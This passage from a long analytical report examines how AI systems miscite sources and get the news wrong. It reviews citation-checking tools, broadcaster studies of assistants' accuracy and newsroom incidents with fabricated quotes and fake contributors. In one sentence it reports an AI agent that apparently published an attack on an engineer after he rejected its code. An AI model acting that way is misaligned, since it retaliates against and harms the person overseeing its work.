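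GPT also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. It reported 16 of 26 trial results correctly (62%), compared with 20 of 23 (87%) for Gemini. The reviewers counted 62 errors in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. These totals are hard to compare with other studies because they come from a single guideline and are not shares of the statements the models made.

### Long reports with references

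A widely useful test would check whether each source cited in long reports from current AI systems supports the claim it is cited for. A 2026 study by Shin, Lee and colleagues, posted as a preprint on the medical research archive medRxiv, mainly measured something easier, although it sounds like that test. *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a news item about the preprint from the health-technology site Yesil Science, announced a shift from fabricated references to "real papers cited for claims they never actually made".

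Shin and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 reviews on heart disease and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the problems were outright fabrications. In 77% of the problems, the PubMed identifier led to a different article.

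A wrong identifier is a reference error and doesn't show whether the paper named in the reference supports the citing sentence. None of the figures in the news item measures support, so the item attributes to a study something that its numbers don't show. Yesil Science does this again when it concludes that popular topics are "just as prone" to errors as niche ones, based on the finding that error rates did not differ significantly between heavily and lightly researched topics (P = 0.052). A P value that close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 is weak evidence of a difference, and it doesn't prove that the rates are the same.

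Shin and colleagues also had a language model check 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. But a model that is good at detecting when an identifier and a title don't match may be much worse at detecting when a conclusion is too broad.

Dassen and colleagues tested whether citations supported the claims in long reports, but only with two small models from Meta, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 8 billion. Each model received up to 15 documents and wrote a report in which every sentence cited one of them. A larger model then judged whether the cited document backed the sentence. It rejected 93 of 301 citations (31%) from the 3-billion-parameter model and 107 of 572 (19%) from the 8-billion-parameter model. In these reports, a correct fact can carry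 the wrong citation. In the paper's example, a model gives the right dose, 100 mg, but cites a document that lists 10 mg. Research agents now run on far stronger models, so their rates are probably lower.

### Software that reads the cited paper

BibAgent, the system that Li and colleagues built, tries to do what a conscientious reviewer would do for every citation in a paper. When it can get the full text of the cited work, it proceeds as follows:

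1. It splits the work into paragraphs, selects the ten closest in meaning to the citing sentence, and narrows these to three.
2. It moves through those paragraphs three sentences at a time. A small language model estimates how likely each group of sentences is to support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
3. If the highest probability of support or of contradiction is above 0.9, BibAgent accepts that verdict. If both are low, or they conflict, it adds the sentences on either side of the citing sentence and tries again.
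4. It sends the remaining cases to a large reasoning model, which answers several times. If fewer than 60% of the answers agree, BibAgent marks the citation as undecidable and shows the passages to a human.

The expensive model therefore handles only the difficult cases. This cut the text processed by 45–79% compared with giving a model the whole paper.

When BibAgent rejects a citation, it records the first test the citation failed. It first checks whether a reader can trace the source, then whether the source is valid evidence (a retracted study isn't), and then whether the sentence reports the content faithfully. Last, it checks whether the sentence extends the finding to other people or settings, or overstates the strength of the evidence. In the paragraph on nurses, the claim about mistakes at work would fail on content and the claim about adults on scope. An editor could use these labels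 to correct distortions before dealing with quibbles.

For paywalled works, BibAgent relies on what other papers report about them. It collects open-access papers that cite the work, groups similar statements together and gives each group a weight, γ, based on how influential the papers in it are. The weights add up to 1. Each group then gets a vote, *v*, of +1 if it supports the citing sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The score is

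*V* = *v*₁γ₁ + *v*₂γ₂ + … + *v*ₖγₖ

When a source is paywalled, BibAgent scores the citation by subtracting the weighted share of papers that contradict the claim from the share that support it. A score above 0.3 counts as support, and one below −0.3 as a wrong citation. Suppose a new paper cites Okafor and Lind's article, which is paywalled, for the claim that evening coffee delays nurses' sleep. If papers with 60% of the weight report the same finding, papers with 30% mention only the questionnaire, and papers with 10% report no delay, the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and BibAgent accepts the citation. It gives no verdict if fewer than six papers are available.

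BibAgent can fail when authors copy claims from one another without reading the original. If most papers wrongly cite Okafor and Lind for the claim that coffee causes insomnia, BibAgent will approve the next paper that does so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reproduce shared misconceptions. This is a serious limitation because widespread misquotations are the most important to catch.

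Li and colleagues tested BibAgent on 6,350 wrong citations. They chose one highly cited recent paper from each of 254 fields and had a language model write 25 sentences that miscited it. A second model and human experts checked the sentences. To prevent models from answering from memory, they used a paper only if every model in a panel had failed ten detailed questions about it.

| Test, with GPT-5 as the underlying model | Ordinary method | BibAgent |
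|---|---|---|
| Full text available | 92.1% (model reads the whole paper) | 98.8% |
| Paywalled, simpler errors only | 36.2% (model searches the web) | 80.3% |

When the full text was available, BibAgent improved on the ordinary method for all 23 models, by 2 to 26 percentage points according to the paper's table, or 5.7 to 19.8 according to its text. Weak models gained most, so the step-by-step procedure seems to make up for some lack of ability.

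However, these scores overstate how well BibAgent does in a single attempt, because it got three attempts at each citation and succeeded if any one of them had both the right verdict and the right explanation. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − (1 − *q*)³. The single-attempt success rate, which is what an editor who runs the software once would get, could therefore be as low as 77% for the score of 98.8% and 42% for the score of 80.3%.

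The benchmark also can't measure how often BibAgent flags correct citations, because all 6,350 of its citations are wrong. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 citations are wrong, about the rate of major errors among human authors in medicine, and that the software catches all 80 but also flags one in ten of the correct ones. It would flag 172 citations, and 92 of them, more than half, would be correct. The paywalled test also favoured BibAgent by using highly cited papers, which many other papers discuss. Many ordinary papers would not have the minimum of six papers discussing them.

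### Warning signs inside the model

Dassen and colleagues take a different approach. Their method, FACTUM, doesn't read the source at all, but measures what happens inside a language model at the moment it writes a citation. Such a model processes text in layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier text, including any retrieved documents. A second component, the feed-forward network, adds associations that the model learned in training. Each contributes a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total:

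new state = old state + attention vector + feed-forward vector

FACTUM calculates four scores from these quantities:

- Contextual alignment is the similarity between the model's state at the citation and the parts of the documents that it is attending to.
- Attention sink use is the share of attention that goes to the very first token of the input. Models seem to use that token when they combine information across a long text.
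- Parametric force is the length of the feed-forward vector, which indicates how strongly learned knowledge changes the state.
- Pathway alignment compares the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

A simple statistical classifier then combines the scores into an estimate of whether the citation is unsupported.

Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations came with stronger feed-forward activity in both models, although earlier researchers had blamed hallucination in search-based systems on too much reliance on what the model learned in training. They attribute the stronger activity to agreement between the document and what the model had learned. If they are right, the method may work badly for news and new research, where the model has learned nothing that could agree with the document, and it might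 flag a correct citation of a surprising new result as suspicious.

FACTUM is not yet accurate enough to rely on. Given one unsupported and one correct citation from the larger model, it ranked the unsupported one as more suspicious 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods is measured against the main rival's weakest result. A much simpler measure, based on how uncertain the model is about its next word, reached 67%.

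FACTUM had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 68.8% on the larger model's citations. Applied to all 572, it would flag about 220, including 74 of the 107 unsupported ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that software could print an asterisk beside suspect citations. At this precision, about two in three asterisks would mark sound citations, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. The scores could still help decide which citations a slower system such as BibAgent should check first. But calculating them requires access to a model's internal workings, which most users of commercial products don't have.

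### Papers that AI systems write themselves

Some AI systems now produce whole papers, including the literature review. In October 2025, Stanford researchers held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems were the main authors as well as reviewers. Federico Bianchi and colleagues described it in *Nature Biotechnology* in January 2026. These papers need stronger safeguards than a researcher's AI-polished manuscript does, because it is possible that no human has read any of the cited works.

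Builders of AI systems that write papers can design them to prevent most invented references. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), the AI agent that writes the paper is not allowed to produce references from memory. Another agent drafts six to ten search queries. An ordinary script runs them in Semantic Scholar, ranks up to 25 results per query by how often other papers cite them, and downloads the database's record for each. It stops once it has 8 to 15 references.

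This procedure guarantees real records, but it could encourage unsupported citations. The agent starts writing with a few popular papers that the script has already chosen. If a sentence needs a specialised study that isn't among them, the agent has to leave the sentence uncited or cite a paper that is merely on the same subject. It would be better to write the claim first, then search for evidence, and drop the claim if the search finds none.

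*Citation Hallucination Determines Success* compared six AI systems that write medical papers and concluded that automatic citation checks should be a core part of evaluating such systems. Adding a group of agents to verify and repair citations raised the best system's score for citation integrity from 40.0 to 90.9 out of 100, and its overall score from 68.9 to 81.8. Yet a single language model used to grade the systems ranked this one last, with a score of 55.5, probably because it read only the finished papers and gave higher scores for fluent writing without checking the references. The ranking by overall score depends partly on how heavily the evaluators chose to weight citations. Even so, developers who rely on an AI grader to improve their systems could easily make the references worse while improving the prose.

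Readers would benefit most from seeing the evidence beside each claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends linking each claim to its own source instead of giving a list at the end. If an AI system also displayed the exact passage, a reader could compare it with the claim in seconds. A reader of the paragraph about nurses would notice at once that the claim about mistakes at work had no passage beside it. The claim about adults would be harder to catch, because the passage beside it, about nurses and sleep, would look like support.

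## How often AI assistants get the news wrong

Questions about the news are especially hard for AI assistants because the right answer can change overnight and a model's training text ends months before the events people ask about. Assistants therefore have to search for newer information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five-option multiple-choice questions about the day's news. The models got 89–97% right when they could search and 51–61% when they could not.

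The share of people who get news from AI chatbots rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 in the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Where an answer can go wrong

When someone asks about the news, the assistant first decides whether to search. If it does, it retrieves a few pages, summarizes them, and attaches links or publishers' names to its statements. Each step can fail, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives examples of failures at every step. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced the report with the BBC.

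An assistant that answers from its training may give outdated facts. In late May 2025, broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini who the pope was, and each named Francis, who had died on 21 April. Gemini's answer had no link and probably came from its training. But Copilot's answer linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, so finding the right page does not always prevent the mistake. Columbia Journalism Review argues that an assistant advertised as having live search is defective if it fails to search when asked a plain question about current events.

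A search can also return the wrong page. Copilot's answer about bird flu described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Satire can cause errors too, because it uses the same names and words as the news it mocks. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's answer repeated a lewd joke from a comedy segment as if it were reporting.

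The model then summarises what it found. Quotations often change at this point, because nothing forces the model to copy them exactly. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The BBC could not find any source for two other quotations in the same answer. A summary can also copy its numbers correctly and still mislead. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. In the source, those 25 were out of the 29 events that scientists had studied in detail, which is 86%.

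Finally, the assistant may credit the wrong publisher. Gemini attributed its account of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links went to CBC. It also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's leader, although SVT had only reported what critics said. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, there was no Nazi salute.

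### The broadcasters' study

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Finland's Yle ran them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in total. Refusals, failed attempts and absent reviewers reduced this to 2,709. The answers were rated by 271 of the broadcasters' journalists, who did not know which assistant had written each one.

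The journalists judged five things:

- Accuracy: whether the facts were right, and whether direct quotations matched the source and named the right speaker.
- Sourcing: whether the sources supported the claims.
- Opinion and fact: whether the answer kept them apart and credited opinions to the right people.
- Editorialisation: whether the answer added a judgement that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster.
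- Context: whether a reader who was not an expert would get a complete picture.

For each, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected the answer. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader, while a harmless error counted as "some issues".

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any size. The most common significant issues were with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The table gives the rates for each assistant, most of them recalculated from the EBU's published counts.

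| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Facts, leaving quotations aside | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations (of answers that had any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Opinion given as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialisation (of answers that drew on the broadcaster) | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% | 6% |
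| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Copilot's weakness on context probably comes from its short answers, as the Swedish reviewers suggested.

The questions differed widely in difficulty. These are the shares of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing, for the hardest and easiest questions:

| Hardest | | Easiest | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | The number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
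| The death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
| The reason for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | The reason two NASA astronauts got stuck in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of working out his tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's reason for not wearing suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reason for wanting Greenland | 16% |

The hard questions involved figures that kept changing, long chains of events, or matters of opinion. By the time of the test, two months after the March earthquake, the death toll was no longer changing much, but the early reports were still online and the assistants mixed them with later ones. Several answers included an estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, which a US Geological Survey model had forecast just after the earthquake. Even for the World Cup question, which has a one-word answer, about eight of roughly 90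 answers were faulty.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, counting extra questions that some broadcasters added. One BBC reviewer complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have written that nobody knew yet. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of guessing to benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer.

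The EBU and the BBC also published a toolkit for AI developers and for people who teach others to use assistants. It contains a checklist for good answers to news questions and a detailed classification of errors for developers to monitor and fix. The study's foreword includes a request for AI companies to regularly publish their own results for each language and country.

### What the 45% consists of

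Gemini accounted for 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing issue. Without Gemini, the share of answers with such an issue falls from 31% to 18% (365 of 2,034), and the share with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors of the four, at 94 of 675 answers. Its main fault was that readers could not check what it wrote. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, which the study automatically counted as a significant sourcing issue. About half of the answers that did have a link also had a significant sourcing issue.

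The 45% combines answers that would misinform a reader with answers that may be true but that the reader can't check. For someone who only wants to know who won an election, the accuracy figures matter most, and the assistants differ little on those. With misquotation included, the EBU puts all four between 18% and 22%, and Gemini loses its advantage. For a journalist who has to confirm a fact before printing it, a missing link is a serious fault in itself.

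### How far the figures can be trusted

The broadcasters had a stake in the result. They were judging how assistants treated their own work, and they want more control over how AI companies use it. Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is among several media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. Some of the broadcasters' standards were also strict. The Dutch reviewers objected when ChatGPT described climate measures as "positive developments", because readers might think the broadcaster had taken a side.

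Two features of the study suggest that the journalists did not simply inflate the number of issues. They did not know which assistant they were rating, and a second team at each broadcaster checked the evidence for every significant issue they reported. This check could remove issues flagged by mistake, but the team did not search the other answers as thoroughly for issues the journalists had missed.

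The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. Each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. Gemini credited sources incorrectly or unverifiably in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. If so, ordinary users would have seen fewer false credits.

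Other features of the test made it easier than ordinary use. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies' software from their websites, but they lifted the blocks while collecting the answers. The broadcasters also had to agree on the questions well in advance, so few questions were about breaking news.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would not produce so wide a range. The assistants may well be worse in some languages, but journalists in some newsrooms may also have been stricter, and the study was not designed to separate these explanations.

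Nobody graded human-written articles in the same way, so the study cannot show whether assistants are less accurate than the news they summarise. Counting minor inaccuracies, 1,304 of the answers (48%) had a factual error. Maier's sources found factual errors in the same share of American newspaper stories. The two figures are hard to compare, because Maier relied on people who knew part of the story at first hand, while the broadcasters' journalists could spend hours on one answer. A newspaper story also usually contains more facts than an assistant's reply. Still, Maier's result is a reason not to judge the 45% as if human journalists made no errors.

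### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over six months. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real. The fall in significant accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. Gemini's rate of accuracy issues fell the most, from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not fall.

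The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity tested in the second round did better than the paid versions tested in the first, despite being at a disadvantage. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are the hardest for assistants.

The broadcasters do not seem to have repeated the study. Advanced Television was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, when the EBU called for rules on AI and news at a UN event in Geneva. The free version of ChatGPT in that test ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the study appeared.

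The best evidence on later models comes from Suzgun and colleagues. Over 14 days in February 2026, they generated 2,100 questions from each day's BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, a place or the words of a quotation. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On a comparable test in 2022, the best systems with search scored about 60%.

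The multiple-choice format raises these scores, and people who ask about the news don't usually have five answers to choose from. Blind guessing would score 20%, and even without search the models got more than half right. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The questions were harder than most that people ask, since each depended on a detail from a single article. But the comparison suggests that an assistant that is excellent at picking the right answer from a list can be much worse at finding it without one.

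Every model did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

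Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the search found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right subject but with different details. The model misread the right page in only 3.3%. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main weakness and that better search would help more than better reasoning.

That conclusion partly reflects the design of the test. A multiple-choice question about one detail cannot detect a missing qualification or an opinion presented as fact, and the broadcasters found many of both. The BBC article was also the answer key, so some of the errors may be disagreements between two sources. If every answer taken from a different source were counted as correct, the overall error rate would fall from about 12% to 8%.

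Accuracy can also vary from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several assistants every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but that assistants sometimes gave outdated policies as current. They also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead people about their rights. Full Fact also found that Grok had misidentified video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv. The larger tests would have missed this kind of error because they used only text.

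A much worse result came from Forum AI in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error.

### Finding the original article

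In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested eight AI search tools for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, giving them excerpts from news articles and asking them to identify the source articles. Their report, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, found that all eight performed poorly. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and their answers rarely indicated uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). Perplexity's error rate was 37%, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025). More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*.

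The 60% is the error rate for identifying who published a pasted paragraph, though news reports sometimes treat it as the share of news answers that are false. Few people use an assistant for this task, and an ordinary search engine does it better because it can look for the exact words, whereas an assistant may return another article about the same event. The test is useful because it measures attribution alone, and its results are consistent with Gemini's poor sourcing in the broadcasters' study a few months later.

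AI assistants sometimes fail to credit a publisher because of legal restrictions. When Suzgun and colleagues asked assistants about facts that the BBC had published, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC forbids AI companies from collecting its articles without permission and has threatened to sue some that do. A company that respects this has to send readers to a second-hand account, however good its search is. A publisher that blocks AI software therefore keeps control of its articles, but assistants are less likely to credit it.

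### False claims and foreign propaganda

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites for reliability, regularly tests whether AI assistants repeat false claims that are circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the ten leading tools repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as more of the tools gained live search.

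This decline is smaller than the headline implies. In 2024 the tools answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood on 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If all the other answers corrected the false claim, the share of questions with a correction rose from 51% to 65%. Users got more false answers and more true ones because the assistants had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of a little over 28% for January 2026, although that test covered 11 tools and only ten false claims.

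None of these figures shows whether people would do better with an ordinary search engine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) made that comparison with NewsGuard's help. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russian shells hit a historic Ukrainian monastery, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

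NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The assistants did this about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery. The first page of search engine results failed to challenge false stories more often than the assistants did, even though NPR judged it leniently. A page passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically.

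The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's debunked most of the false stories. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half of them, and most of those summaries failed. People who never open an assistant still see these summaries, and Google gives users no way to turn its summaries off. NPR also describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries, although few of those claims were fabricated.

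Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. Some did contain a warning, but not where most people would see it. Meta AI's answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A note that no official source confirmed the claim appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

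NPR's result is encouraging but rests on just 15 stories. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse on stories that Russia had spread. All the questions were in English. In a separate test, NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. DeepSeek's answer repeated a false figure of more than a third of the population and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When NPR and NewsGuard asked in English about a petition against the president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

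Assistants do much worse with false assumptions that no fact-checker has examined. Suzgun and colleagues took ordinary news questions and changed one detail in each, as a user who misremembered the story might. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, with GPT-5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing the mistake did not always lead to a right answer.

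The two tests probably differ because well-known propaganda attracts articles that refute it, and an assistant with search can find them. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more false information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A user who misremembers a minister's name or the date of a vote will rarely find an article that corrects that mistake.

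## How AI-written errors get into newspapers and news sites

AI-written errors reach newspapers through freelancers, supplements that publishers buy from other companies, and the tools their own reporters use. Some websites publish AI-written text with no sign of an editor. In most known cases, someone could have caught the error in a few minutes, but nobody checked, often because each person assumed that someone else had.

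### A reading list of invented books

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published "Heat Index", a 64-page guide to the summer. Its reading list credited real novelists with books they never wrote. It listed *Tidewater* as a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm* as an Andy Weir thriller about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI. According to *Fictional fiction* (Bauder, 2025), more than half the books on the list did not exist. Like many fabricated references, the fake entries combined a well-known name with a title that suited it.

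Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to research the list and had not checked the results. He was working for King Features, which supplies newspapers with comics and columns and is owned by the publisher Hearst. King Features banned AI-written material, but Buscaglia had not told the company he used AI. Bauder could not establish who at King Features was supposed to edit Buscaglia's work.

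The newspaper did not check the guide either. Its circulation department had bought it to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. An executive at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, admitted to 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide because they assumed a newspaper publisher would have edited it (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The cover carried the newspaper's name and gave readers no sign that the content came from outside, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

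*The Philadelphia Inquirer* had printed the guide three days before the *Sun-Times*, but the first public warning Ragan found came on Monday evening, when a book blogger posted a photo of the list on Instagram. By the next morning the photo had spread on social media. When a colleague alerted Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, she thought the photo was an AI-generated joke.

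The book titles were easy to catch because many people know what Allende and Weir have written. The guide's article on hammocks also cited journal references that seem to have been invented or impossible to verify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Those references might well have gone unnoticed without the reading list.

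### Contributors and experts who do not exist

Unlike Buscaglia, some contributors are not real people. *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news site, published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). The editors suspected nothing until the supposed author sent an invoice with a different name on it. *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way a year earlier. In both cases the editors had failed to check who the writer was, and they discovered the fraud only because the writer asked to be paid, which a fake contributor who wanted only publicity would not have done.

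News outlets can also quote experts who don't exist. Waugh (2026) reported one case in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. A reporter may email such an expert and quote the reply accurately, so an editor who compares the quotation with the email will find nothing wrong. The editor would also have to ask how the reporter knows that the expert exists. For a therapist, a video call or a professional register would usually answer that question.

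### Quotations from reporters' own tools

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site *Ars Technica* published an article about an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said, and he pointed this out. Two days later the site replaced the article with an apology, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The apology, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), confirms that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

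Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported that the site had fired Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter. Edwards said he had been working from bed with a fever and had used an experimental AI tool to extract exact passages from his source material. Copilot had similarly been asked only to format real references for the retracted PNAS commentary. But a language model asked to copy a passage can still paraphrase it.

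A text search of the source would have exposed the error in seconds, since it would not contain words that Shambaugh never wrote or said. The article had a second author, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), so at least two people could have run that search before an editor saw the text.

*The New York Times* made a similar mistake in 2026, when it presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him, Tobitt reports. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* published made-up quotations, passages and people in a May 2026 article about an official economic report on protecting drinking water, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) ("*Berlingske* employee returns to work after invented quotes").

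More editing does not necessarily remove errors. Rosenbaum (2026) admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book *The Future of Truth* still contained 26 faulty quotations after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors usually leave quotations alone when they polish a text, because changing a speaker's words would be a mistake. An invented quotation can therefore get through several rounds of editing unless someone compares it with the source.

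### Sites with nobody to call

In spring 2026 a website called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, within about two months. One appeared in an article about an Alabama man missing in Japan, and another in one about a 3D model of somebody's favourite character. The EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site published another article, which quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen". The EFF's account appears in Techdirt's *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026).

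The EFF could not prove that a language model wrote the articles. But a person inventing quotations would have little reason to put a digital rights expert in an article about a 3D model, while a language model prompted for a news story with expert comment might well do so. There is no sign that anyone at the site checked the articles, and asking for a correction, the usual remedy, also failed.

More established sites may also publish stories faster than anyone can check them. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that, in October 2026, one writer who appeared to make heavy use of AI was producing most of the business news site *Quartz*, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that is less than ten minutes per story, which leaves almost no time to phone a source or read a long document, though the pace does not prove that the stories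 contain errors.

### How much newspaper text is AI-written

People found these cases by noticing an error or a fake name, so the cases don't show how common AI-written news is. The best estimate comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

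| Articles from summer 2025 | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All articles | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| Opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* | 4.6% |
| Other articles in those three newspapers | 0.7% |

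A minority of small newspapers account for much of the AI use. Among those with a circulation below 100,000, the average share of flagged articles was 8.5%, but at half of them it was below 3%. The share also varied by owner. It was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but below 1% at the newspapers owned by Hearst, whose subsidiary sold "Heat Index".

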